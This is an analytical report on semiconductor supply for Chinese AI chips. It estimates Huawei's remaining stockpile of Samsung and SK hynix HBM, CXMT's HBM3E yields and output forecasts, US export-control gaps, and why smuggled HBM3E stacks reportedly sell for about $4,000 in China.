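Buyers had plenty of warning, because the US government had signalled the HBM control for nine months before BIS announced it on 2 December 2024, according to AI Frontiers. Exporters had until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, or about 240,000 a day. AI Frontiers values them at more than $1 billion, which works out at $140 or more per stack.

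Samsung could hardly have made that many stacks from scratch in four weeks. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of work on a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, so most of the stacks were presumably finished or well under way when BIS made its announcement. Patel and colleagues say Samsung had memory available for China because it had failed to enter the supply chain for Western accelerators. Samsung would also have known from the long warning that its Chinese market was about to close.

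Huawei could not order the memory directly. Samsung and SK hynix both say they have done no business with Huawei since the US restrictions of 2020, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold the memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. That is compatible with Samsung's denial.

AI Frontiers recommends that the US government give much less notice of future controls. It acknowledges that moving faster makes it harder to win allies' approval first, but argues that speed matters more.

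### Where the 13 million comes from

According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, including the 7 million in December. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes. On these figures, Samsung had directly supplied 4.4 million stacks before the announcement.

AI Frontiers instead says that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million after it. The total is the same, and the 6 million is the sum of SemiAnalysis's 4.4 million and 1.6 million. AI Frontiers therefore seems to have used the same estimate, but attributed the indirect supplies to Samsung and assumed that they all arrived before December. SemiAnalysis's version is probably better, because it allows for some of the memory to have come from SK hynix, whose memory AI Frontiers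 itself says Huawei also uses, though less than Samsung's.

Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks. The three accounts probably depend on SemiAnalysis's estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, all three are wrong.

It is less clear who owns the memory. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues said Huawei had all 13 million stacks, but by September they were describing the stacks as China's. Both times they said the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, that leaves no allowance for packages that fail in manufacturing.

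### Korean memory inside the 910C

In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Its main findings became public on 3 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that multiple samples contained parts from all three companies. According to GMX's summary, the memory was HBM2E from both Samsung and SK hynix.

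The number of samples matters because a single chip might have been early or unusual. The teardown is good evidence that Huawei put foreign HBM2E into chips it sold, as expected if it were using up a stockpile. The SK hynix memory also fits SemiAnalysis's view that not all of the stock came directly from Samsung.

But a teardown cannot show how many stacks are still in storage, and the published findings do not indicate whether the stacks in the samples came from the stockpile or from the alleged CoAsia and Faraday trade.

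### Epoch AI's estimate of what is left

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025. It estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip with 64 GB of memory, and 610,000 910Cs in that period. Each 910B needs four of the 16 GB stacks, and each 910C needs eight.

The finished chips therefore contain 1.2 million and 4.88 million stacks, or 6.08 million in total. Epoch AI also assumes that only 80% of packages work and that the memory in the others is lost. Dividing 6.08 million by 0.8 gives 7.6 million stacks used, which leaves 2.8 million at the start of 2026. At the same loss rate, each working 910C uses up ten stacks, so the remaining stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

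The whole calculation fits in one line:

further 910Cs = (13 million × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

Both of Epoch AI's 80% figures are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. The table shows how many more 910Cs Huawei could make if either figure were ten percentage points higher or lower.

| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
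| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either assumption can halve the result or raise it by nearly half. If Huawei had received only about 58% of the stacks, it would have used them all by the end of 2025. If it had received all of them, as SemiAnalysis's April 2025 account implies, it could make 540,000 more 910Cs at 80% yield.

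Huawei's share could also change. The 20% that Epoch AI assigns to other companies is 2.6 million stacks, almost as many as it estimates Huawei has left. Some of those companies design chips that use HBM2E and may have used up their memory. Any that still have memory could sell it to Huawei.

### How many chips has Huawei already made?

Estimates of Huawei's past production differ even more than the table allows for. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, far fewer than SemiAnalysis estimates.

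The next table repeats the calculation with these figures, keeping Huawei's share and the yield at 80%. In the SemiAnalysis rows, every chip counts as a 910B unless SemiAnalysis identifies it as a 910C. The Bloomberg row uses Epoch AI's figure for 910Bs.

| Production figures | Stacks used | Stacks left | Further 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7.6 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 and a quarter of 2024 | 7.9 million | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
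| SemiAnalysis, 2025 and all of 2024 | 9.8 million | 0.6 million | about 60,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources for the 910C | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | 590,000 |

The two SemiAnalysis rows differ because it is unclear when the stockpile began. Epoch AI says Huawei built it up in the last few months of 2024, in which case chips made earlier that year used other memory. AI Frontiers describes nine months of aggressive buying. If some of the 13 million stacks arrived in the spring or summer, Huawei may have used some of them before the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining stockpile would be too high.

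Bloomberg's figures give a result very close to the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026. This may be a coincidence, but a company that knew how much memory it had would presumably plan production to match. This match is the best reason to think Epoch AI's estimate is too low. However, a production target is only indirect evidence of how much memory Huawei had in stock, and Huawei may also have been counting on memory from other sources.

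### Will it last through 2026?

Epoch AI forecasts production of 430,000 910Cs in 2026, rather than 280,000, because it assumes that smuggled memory went into some of the 910Cs made in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly uncertain and speculative", and the extra chips are possible only if the smuggled stacks were a type that the 910C can use.

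The model then assumes that Huawei will use all of this memory in 2026. That is reasonable, since customers want the chips and the newer Ascends can't use HBM2E, but the forecast isn't based on observed use of the stock. If Huawei kept making 910Cs at the 2025 rate of about 51,000 a month, memory for 280,000 chips would last until mid-June 2026, and memory for 430,000 until mid-September. At a slower rate, it could last into 2027.

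Logic dies are unlikely to have run out before memory did. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last up to nine more months, but they thought SMIC was making enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs. They predicted many of those dies would go unused for lack of memory.

SemiAnalysis expected the memory shortage to arrive by the end of 2025, sooner than Epoch AI does. As evidence that the Chinese government was worried too, it pointed to that year's trade talks, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. Notebookcheck also wrote in October 2025 that the stockpiled memory was quickly running out, but it drew partly on SemiAnalysis.

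The evidence from 2026 is consistent with a shrinking stockpile but does not prove it. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that no more 910C chips were available. That date falls between the two run-out dates calculated above. But the chip could also have sold out because customers had ordered everything Huawei planned to make, even if Huawei had plenty of memory.

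Prices are also hard to interpret. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a 910C board cost more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year. Its sources blamed the rising cost of HBM for higher prices across the industry. Huawei had already paid for the memory it bought in 2024, so the increase might mean that it now has to buy HBM2E for the 910C at current prices. But the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, rose by a larger percentage, from about 60,000 yuan to over 80,000. Strong demand for AI chips could explain both increases.

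Reuters' sources also said that Chinese chipmakers had relied more on grey-market HBM since the controls. This is better evidence of scarcity, but it covers several companies, and the sources did not specify which generation of memory they were buying. Stan relayed in November that Huawei had reportedly asked customers to find their own HBM. This is weak evidence about the stockpile because the request concerned the 960DT, which needs newer memory.

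All of this is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation that the stockpile will be gone by the end of 2026, and the fact that the 910C has sold out mildly supports it. Bloomberg's lower figure for 2025 production is still the clearest evidence against it, but even that would leave only about a year's supply at the rate Huawei reportedly planned. If Huawei delivers large numbers of new 910Cs well into 2027, either it had more memory than Epoch AI thinks or it is still getting HBM2E from somewhere else.

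Epoch AI expects that once the stockpile is gone, China's output of AI chips with HBM will depend on how much HBM domestic companies can make and smugglers can bring in. Domestic HBM production was still very small at the start of 2026. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT was then using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM.

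## How much HBM Chinese companies can make

CXMT started mass-producing HBM3E in November 2026, according to a report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, summarised that December in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). The bank put CXMT's yield, the share of output that works, at about 40%. Two days earlier, the Japanese brokerage Nomura had estimated about 25%. Either way, Chinese memory won't replace foreign memory soon. Morgan Stanley expects domestic factories to make enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 accelerators, and expects more than 80% of the AI chips China ships that year to go without it. Those figures imply shipments of more than 4 million chips.

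### Where output is lost

The first step in making HBM is producing DRAM wafers, and CXMT probably loses most of its potential output at this step. Wang and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in June 2026, expected most of CXMT's DRAM that year to come from its G4 process, which is roughly equivalent to what foreign makers call 1z. On a mature 1z line, 85% to 90% of dies work. CXMT's yield is probably lower, especially for HBM dies, which are larger and have to meet stricter requirements. SemiAnalysis assumes that only 35% of CXMT's HBM dies pass their first test.

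US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. CXMT relies on older immersion machines from the Dutch company ASML, many of them stockpiled. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese factories can print finer features with these machines by exposing a wafer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects. Micron made an equivalent of CXMT's next process, G5, without newer machines, so G5 is possible, but SemiAnalysis expects it to be harder to design for and manufacture.

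The next step is to etch the through-silicon vias and fill them with metal. An Epoch AI appendix on hybrid bonding, a newer way of joining dies that shares many of the same steps, lists via-etching tools from America's Lam Research as controlled and those from Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. It lists the tools for filling the vias as controlled. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading via-making equipment from Japanese suppliers but had not yet installed what it needed to convert its ordinary DRAM lines.

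Factories then thin the wafers and cut them into dies. Japanese companies such as DISCO make much of the equipment for this, which Epoch AI says faces limited or no restrictions. The main difficulty is skill, because thin dies crack and warp easily. SemiAnalysis gives one yield for the wafer stage and another for the later work, so it's unclear how many dies CXMT loses in thinning alone.

Export controls cover the advanced bonding machines that Hanmi, a South Korean supplier, makes for stacking. Patel and colleagues don't consider these machines essential, because a factory can run older ones more slowly without adding much to the cost. Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM, yet they assume a 70% yield for the later stages, twice the yield at the wafer stage. By their numbers, better DRAM dies would help CXMT more than better stacking.

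Makers test the finished stack last. Epoch AI lists tools for checking alignment and finding flaws as not subject to export controls. Testing cannot repair a bad stack, but makers also test each die before stacking, which avoids wasting a great deal of memory.

### How small losses add up

If CXMT stacked its dies without testing them first, an eight-layer stack would work only if all eight dies happened to be good. At a 35% yield, that would happen about once in 4,400 attempts. Testing first lets the company discard the 65% of dies that are bad before they ruin good ones. Multiplying the 35% die yield by the 70% yield of later stages gives SemiAnalysis's overall yield of about 25%.

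A later-stage yield of 70% means that each of the eight layers succeeds about 95.6% of the time, if the risk is the same for every layer. At that rate, a little under 60% of twelve-layer stacks would work. The effect on output is larger than this suggests, because taller stacks also use more dies:

| From 1,000 HBM dies | Eight layers | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that pass the first test | 350 | 350 |
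| Stacks attempted | 44 | 29 |
| Stacks that work | 31 | 17 |
| Good dies in working stacks | 245 | 205 |

If CXMT made the taller stacks, it would get 44% fewer stacks and about 16% less memory in total. This simple model leaves out the base die and the extra difficulty of thinning dies for a taller stack, so the real losses are probably larger. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation of why Huawei offers a 96 GB Ascend 950DT with eight-layer stacks.

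If each layer succeeded 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks and 78% of twelve-layer stacks would work. But with 35% of dies passing the first test, the overall yield for eight-layer stacks would still be only 30%. To raise that to 60%, CXMT would also have to double the share of dies that pass.

### The 20% to 30% yield and where it came from

CXMT has moved through the HBM generations quickly. In February 2026, AI Frontiers described it as making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. Wang and colleagues reported that by June it was struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 steadily and having more trouble with twelve layers. They thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would want in 2027.

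On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities (date from Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, an early run before a product is fully proven, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

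The 20% to 30% yield for CXMT that the trade press repeated in November comes from Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October. Reuters attributed the figure to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who put SK hynix's yield at about 70%. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) repeated the figure the same day and credited Reuters, and later articles that repeat it add no new evidence.

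SemiAnalysis's 25% falls in the middle of that range, but it is a modelling assumption for eight-layer HBM3, published four months earlier. SemiAnalysis expected a lower yield for twelve-layer HBM3E. Nomura's 25% does refer to the final yield of CXMT's HBM, but Nomura published it five weeks after Reuters and may have used the same information. The figures are therefore less independent than they appear.

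Morgan Stanley said its own checks found a yield of about 40%. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), a Chinese article published the same day as the bank's report, presented this as an improvement on the 20% to 30% reported earlier. Reuters' sources said CXMT had sent customers both a standard version and one modified to raise yields, so its yield may have improved that much since October. The estimates may instead refer to different stages of production. Nomura's figure is for yield after final testing, but it is unclear what Morgan Stanley's covers. If 40% of dies passed their first test and 70% of stacks survived the later stages, the final yield would be 28%, close to Nomura's estimate. A final yield of 25% to 40% is a reasonable range for late 2026, with better evidence for the lower half.

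Morgan Stanley's report of mass production also seems to conflict with Downing, who wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Both may be right, because a factory that entered mass production in November would have shipped little by the end of the month. Reuters' sources had expected "limited production" to begin around then.

A working Chinese stack may still be slower than a foreign one. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E in tests. Stacks limited to HBM3's standard speed would leave a 950DT almost a fifth short of its advertised bandwidth. A chip designer might accept that if it had no alternative, but SemiAnalysis believes Chinese designers would still prefer foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it.

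*中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing CXMT's product. 快科技 expects CXMT to follow the standard design that Samsung and SK hynix use, because it has several customers, while Huawei develops a custom version for its own processors.

### Other memory makers and the packaging firms

XMC, a smaller memory company, adds little for now. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output. Epoch AI expects SwaySure, based in Shenzhen, and JHICC, in Fujian province, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but it gives no separate forecast for either and doesn't count them in its estimates for 2026 to 2028.

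Packaging firms may matter more in the short term. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make the vias and assemble the stacks themselves, whereas in China several companies share this work. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, two large packaging companies, were building capacity to make the vias and stack CXMT's dies. Tongfu has worked closely with CXMT for some time, and Wang and colleagues think its skills have gradually improved, though probably not to the level of the foreign memory makers.

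CXMT also has two packaging and testing firms, Peyton and Xinfeng, next to or very near its main factory in Hefei. Xinfeng gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Having several companies work on the same problem could speed up learning and makes export controls harder to design. If the US government stopped CXMT from buying a stacking machine, a packaging firm might buy it and do the work instead. Patel and colleagues therefore argue for controls on the whole country rather than on one company.

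CXMT is building its own HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai for 17.1 billion yuan. 林 and 장 both report that its opening has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. If so, the stacks made in November presumably came from another site or a partner. Delays like this can limit output even when CXMT has enough good dies.

### Three forecasts for 2026

Published forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of about five, partly because they measure different things. The table converts them to stacks. Epoch AI's stack count is inferred from its accelerator forecast.

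| Forecast | Stacks | Accelerators | Stacks in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million | 250,000 to 300,000 | 8 |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million, if "dies" means stacks | About 600,000 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1.2 to 1.6 million | 240,000 | 4 |

AI Frontiers forecast 7 million "dies", mostly HBM3, and said these would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of the finished packages worked. The arithmetic works only if "dies" meant stacks, since 7 million divided by eight, times 70%, is 612,500. Seven million dies would make at most 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 accelerators at the same 70% yield. Because 875,000 stacks would be much closer to the other two forecasts, AI Frontiers may have either written "dies" when it meant stacks or failed to convert dies into stacks. It called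 the estimate highly uncertain.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis give similar numbers of accelerators, but these would need different numbers of stacks. SemiAnalysis's figure is for the Ascend 910C, which takes eight stacks, while Epoch AI's is for the 96 GB 950DT, which takes four. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips therefore contain 960,000 stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, so CXMT and XMC would have to make about 1.2 million stacks in total. If a fifth of the packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, they would have to make nearly 1.6 million.

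Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It treats 30,000 as the rate for December 2026 and allows five months to turn wafers into accelerators, so a chip completed that month uses memory from wafers started by July. If CXMT increased production steadily, it would start about 86,000 HBM wafers between January and July, plus at most 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. At 30,000 a month for the whole year, it would start 360,000. Epoch AI says these two timing assumptions cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

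The yields provide a rough check on this result. An eight-layer, 24 GB stack needs 24-gigabit dies. At the density of SK hynix's HBM3, each die would cover 150 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer would hold about 420. With an overall yield of 25%, each wafer gives about 13 stacks, and 86,000 to 111,000 wafers give 1.1 to 1.4 million. That is close to what Epoch AI's forecast implies, although CXMT's dies may well be larger than SK hynix's.

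To make AI Frontiers' 7 million stacks, CXMT would have to put about 30,000 wafers a month into HBM all year, a rate SemiAnalysis expects it to reach only in December. The 30,000 figure assumes about 20 stacks per wafer, using smaller 16-gigabit dies like those in the first HBM3. Higher yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but the evidence from later in the year gives little reason to assume them.

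That evidence makes even the lower forecasts look optimistic. CXMT was making HBM3E only in small quantities at the end of August, and mass production reportedly began in November, too late for most of that memory to reach a finished accelerator in 2026. Huawei could have built 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory only if CXMT and XMC had made about a million suitable stacks by then, and SemiAnalysis's account of CXMT's difficulties in June makes that unlikely. Output in 2026 was probably well below a million stacks, and much of the growth that Epoch AI expected was probably delayed until 2027.

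### Why China could catch up soon

CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity it could use to make HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that capacity to grow from about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 500,000 at the end of 2028. Nine months earlier, SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT to reach only 490,000 by 2030. Nomura now expects about 600,000 by 2030. HBM takes up a small part of this capacity. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

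The Chinese government could push CXMT to increase HBM production faster. If the company used half of its end-2026 capacity for HBM, it could make about 27 million stacks a year even at a 25% yield. It would first need far more equipment for making vias and stacking dies, but it would have enough basic DRAM wafers.

Yields also tend to rise with experience. 快科技 repeats earlier reports that Samsung and SK hynix began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10% to 20%, compared with about 70% now. Neither company publishes its yields, so this comparison is shaky, but it suggests that CXMT's initial yield is not unusually low. Morgan Stanley gives a target of 50% to 70% for the second quarter of 2027. At 60%, each wafer would produce about 31 stacks instead of 13, so output would more than double without more wafers.

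SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates make Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 plausible. Assuming a five-month delay, accelerators finished that year would use memory from about 385,000 wafers. Those wafers would produce roughly 5 million stacks at a 25% yield or 8 million at 40%. Morgan Stanley's 800,000 accelerators would need 3.2 million stacks if each used four, or 6.4 million if each used eight.

China is also strong in some of the skills that future HBM will require. YMTC, its leading flash memory maker, already bonds whole wafers together in its products. 林 relays South Korean reports that Samsung and SK hynix recently licensed this technology for their own flash memory. Bonding DRAM dies into an HBM stack is a different task, but it requires some of the same tools and experience.

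Epoch AI thinks CXMT could reasonably make ten times as many HBM wafers by 2030 as at the end of 2026, based on forecasts that it will triple its DRAM capacity and use more than 30% of it for HBM. Nomura's lower forecast of 600,000 DRAM wafers in total would imply about sixfold growth if a similar share went to HBM. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for all Chinese makers, they produce 2 million DRAM wafers a month and HBM production increases eighteenfold.

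### Why it could take longer

CXMT has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer yields more than three times as much memory when it is used for ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, and Wang and colleagues say ordinary DRAM also earns CXMT much higher margins. Buyers are easy to find, since Morgan Stanley estimates that world DRAM supply will fall about 17% short of demand in 2026 and 15% short in 2027. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. The prospectus for its stock-market listing allocates 29.5 billion yuan to production lines and research but lists no HBM project. SemiAnalysis expects government pressure to outweigh these incentives over time, and its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 already allow for this.

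Samsung is selling HBM4 and has shipped samples of its successor, so CXMT is at least one generation behind even if its HBM3E performs as advertised. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028, up from 1% in 2025. Its share of working stacks would be smaller if its yields were still below average. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if the gap narrowed that quickly, Chinese chip designers would be short of memory for years.

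Equipment could become a more serious limit. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected new US restrictions. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it will struggle to expand production or move to newer generations. That forecast assumes CXMT cannot keep buying the tools it needs. The December 2024 rules claim US control over foreign-made tools that contain chips produced with American technology, but they exempt companies from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with their own export controls. Via-etching tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron, for example, are uncontrolled, so CXMT could keep buying them.

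The US government could make it harder for CXMT to buy tools by adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American suppliers cannot sell to without a hard-to-get licence. CXMT was not on the list in September 2025 or February 2026, and Reuters' October 2026 account of the controls on CXMT does not mention it being listed. According to AI Frontiers, the US government put CXMT on a narrower list that affects only business with the Department of War, after Japan lobbied heavily on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, but it seems to have shelved the idea during trade talks with China.

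A listing might not cover all of CXMT's factories. In November 2025, BIS suspended for one year a rule that would have extended restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. Even if it were in force, the rule might not cover two of the companies that run CXMT's factories, because CXMT holds only about 31% of the economic interest in them, although agreements with other shareholders give it more than 70% of the votes. BIS would therefore probably have to list those companies by name. To stop sales by Tokyo Electron, BIS would also have to get Japan's cooperation or withdraw the exemption for Japanese companies, a step that AI Frontiers recommends only as a last resort.

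## Why a stack can sell for $4,000

The $4,000 price comes from one Shenzhen broker, who told The Information that a single HBM3E stack cost about that much in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. That is roughly a four- to thirteenfold increase, depending on what "several hundred" meant. The press accounts do not include the stack's capacity or the size of a typical sale. The price works out to about $167 per gigabyte if the stack holds 24 GB, or $111 if it holds 36 GB.

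Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites sources who said that grey-market HBM typically costs Chinese chipmakers several times what buyers outside China pay. This supports the direction of the change, though not the figure. The article appeared almost two months before The Information's report, so it wasn't repeating that report.

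### What the same memory costs elsewhere

Large customers buy HBM under long-term contracts that set the quantity and price well in advance. Buyers without a contract have to use the spot market, where sellers offer whatever they have available. In August 2026, 东方财富网's *HBM现货价格飙至长协五倍* (2026) reported that, according to the research firm MegaGrid Supply, a 36 GB HBM3E stack cost $2,100 on the spot market and 500,000 to 700,000 won (about $370 to $510) under a long-term contract.

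Memory makers rarely publish contract prices, so these figures need checking against other sources. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference that SK hynix was charging Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association says HBM4 sells for about twice as much as the previous generation. Halving Cantor's prices gives $16 to $20 per gigabyte for HBM3E, or roughly $580 to $720 for 36 GB. That is somewhat higher than MegaGrid's range, perhaps because Cantor's prices include deliveries in 2027.

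| Price of a 36 GB HBM3E stack | Per stack | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term contract, August 2026 | $370 to $510 | $10 to $14 |
| Inferred from HBM4 contracts | $580 to $720 | $16 to $20 |
| Spot market, August 2026 | $2,100 | $58 |
| Shenzhen broker, November 2026 | $4,000 | $111 |

Epoch AI assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM in one of its scenarios and called this very conservative. That price is close to what a large customer pays for legal memory.

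The broker's price is about eight to eleven times MegaGrid's contract price but less than twice its spot price. A smuggled stack sells for roughly $3,500 more than a contract one. About $1,600 of that is a premium that any buyer without a contract would pay, in any country. The other $1,900 or so is a Chinese premium, which covers the cost and risk of smuggling the memory in and whatever profit the sellers can make there. If the broker meant a 24 GB stack, the spot price would be nearer $1,400 and the Chinese premium about $2,600. The comparison is rough, since spot prices may have moved between August and November.

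Smuggled stacks seem to have carried hardly any premium a year earlier, when they sold for several hundred dollars, about what HBM3E costs under contract. One likely reason is that few Chinese accelerators could use it. Huawei was building the 910C with stockpiled HBM2E, and its 950DT was still a year away.

### The worldwide shortage

The nine largest technology companies are on course to spend $957 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $465 billion in 2025, according to 권 (2026), in *[수출 1조달러 시대] 수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*. They spend much of that money on memory, and manufacturers can't build factories fast enough to keep up. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose from $1.65 in April 2025 to $27.50 in October 2026. An 8-gigabit chip holds one gigabyte, so this old PC memory now costs more per gigabyte than HBM3E under MegaGrid's contract prices.

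By June, a wafer of ordinary DRAM was bringing in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, as 이데일리 reported in *HBM보다 수익성 높은 범용D램…내년 HBM 몸값 더 뛴다* (2026). So memory makers will want higher HBM prices before they convert more production lines to it.

The move to HBM4 makes the shortage worse for now. HBM4 has lower yields than HBM3E, so makers use more DRAM for each working stack. South Korea's exports of DRAM for AI chips fell by 13% in quantity between May and July 2026, but rose by 7.5% in value.

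Long-term contracts then push most of the shortage onto buyers without them. Samsung has reportedly committed about 70% of its memory capacity to such contracts until 2031. Suppose the whole industry did the same, and buyers wanted 110 units when factories could make only 100. If contract customers received their 70, the other buyers would want 40 units but have only 30 available. An industry-wide shortage of about 9% would become a 25% shortage for buyers without contracts, and the spot price could rise a long way before enough of them stopped trying to buy.

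Even customers with contracts are short of HBM. Samsung's contract customers do not get everything they have ordered, and Cantor heard that makers had already sold all their HBM for 2027. Cantor also heard that Nvidia was prioritizing eight-layer stacks over twelve-layer ones so that it could still ship about 15 million processors. The same number of DRAM dies makes 50% more stacks at eight layers than at twelve.

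Forecasters expect the shortage to last. TrendForce predicts that the average price of HBM will rise by 121% in 2027, partly because of a shift to the more expensive HBM4 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). The brokerage Meritz found that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and AMD together wanted 95 to 100 billion gigabits of HBM for 2028, which is 1.7 to 1.8 times what market researchers had expected the whole world to buy (박, 2026, *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?*). Some of this demand may not be real, since customers who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to over-order.

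### What a buyer can afford

An accelerator needs memory and logic in fixed proportions. A spare logic die is useless without HBM, and more logic dies do nothing to make up for missing stacks. Huawei appears to have more logic dies than it has memory for, so a few missing stacks can leave an entire accelerator unfinished. The buyer will then judge a stack by the value of the accelerator it completes, which can be far more than the stack cost to make:

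highest price per stack = (value of the finished accelerator − cost of everything else) ÷ number of stacks

The cost of everything else includes only money that the buyer hasn't spent yet. If a company already owns logic dies that it couldn't otherwise use or sell, using them costs it nothing extra, so it can pay more for memory.

Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, but noted that no authoritative figure existed. Four stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000. That leaves $4,000 for the logic dies, packaging, circuit board, testing and Huawei's profit, which seems too little.

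Huawei's newer prices change the result. Reuters' sources said in September that Huawei had raised its indicated price for a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier. The July price was therefore probably between $25,000 and $31,000. The table shows the highest price a buyer could pay for each of the four stacks, using illustrative costs for the other parts.

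| Value of a finished 950DT | Other parts cost $3,000 | Other parts cost $5,000 | Other parts cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $4,250 | $3,750 | $2,500 |
| $25,000 (low estimate for July) | $5,500 | $5,000 | $3,750 |
| $37,000 (September quote) | $8,500 | $8,000 | $6,750 |

At the September price, a buyer could afford $4,000 a stack even if the other parts are expensive and some packages fail. If only 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, and the other parts cost $5,000, the buyer could pay up to $6,150 a stack. At Epoch AI's price, the limit would be $2,750.

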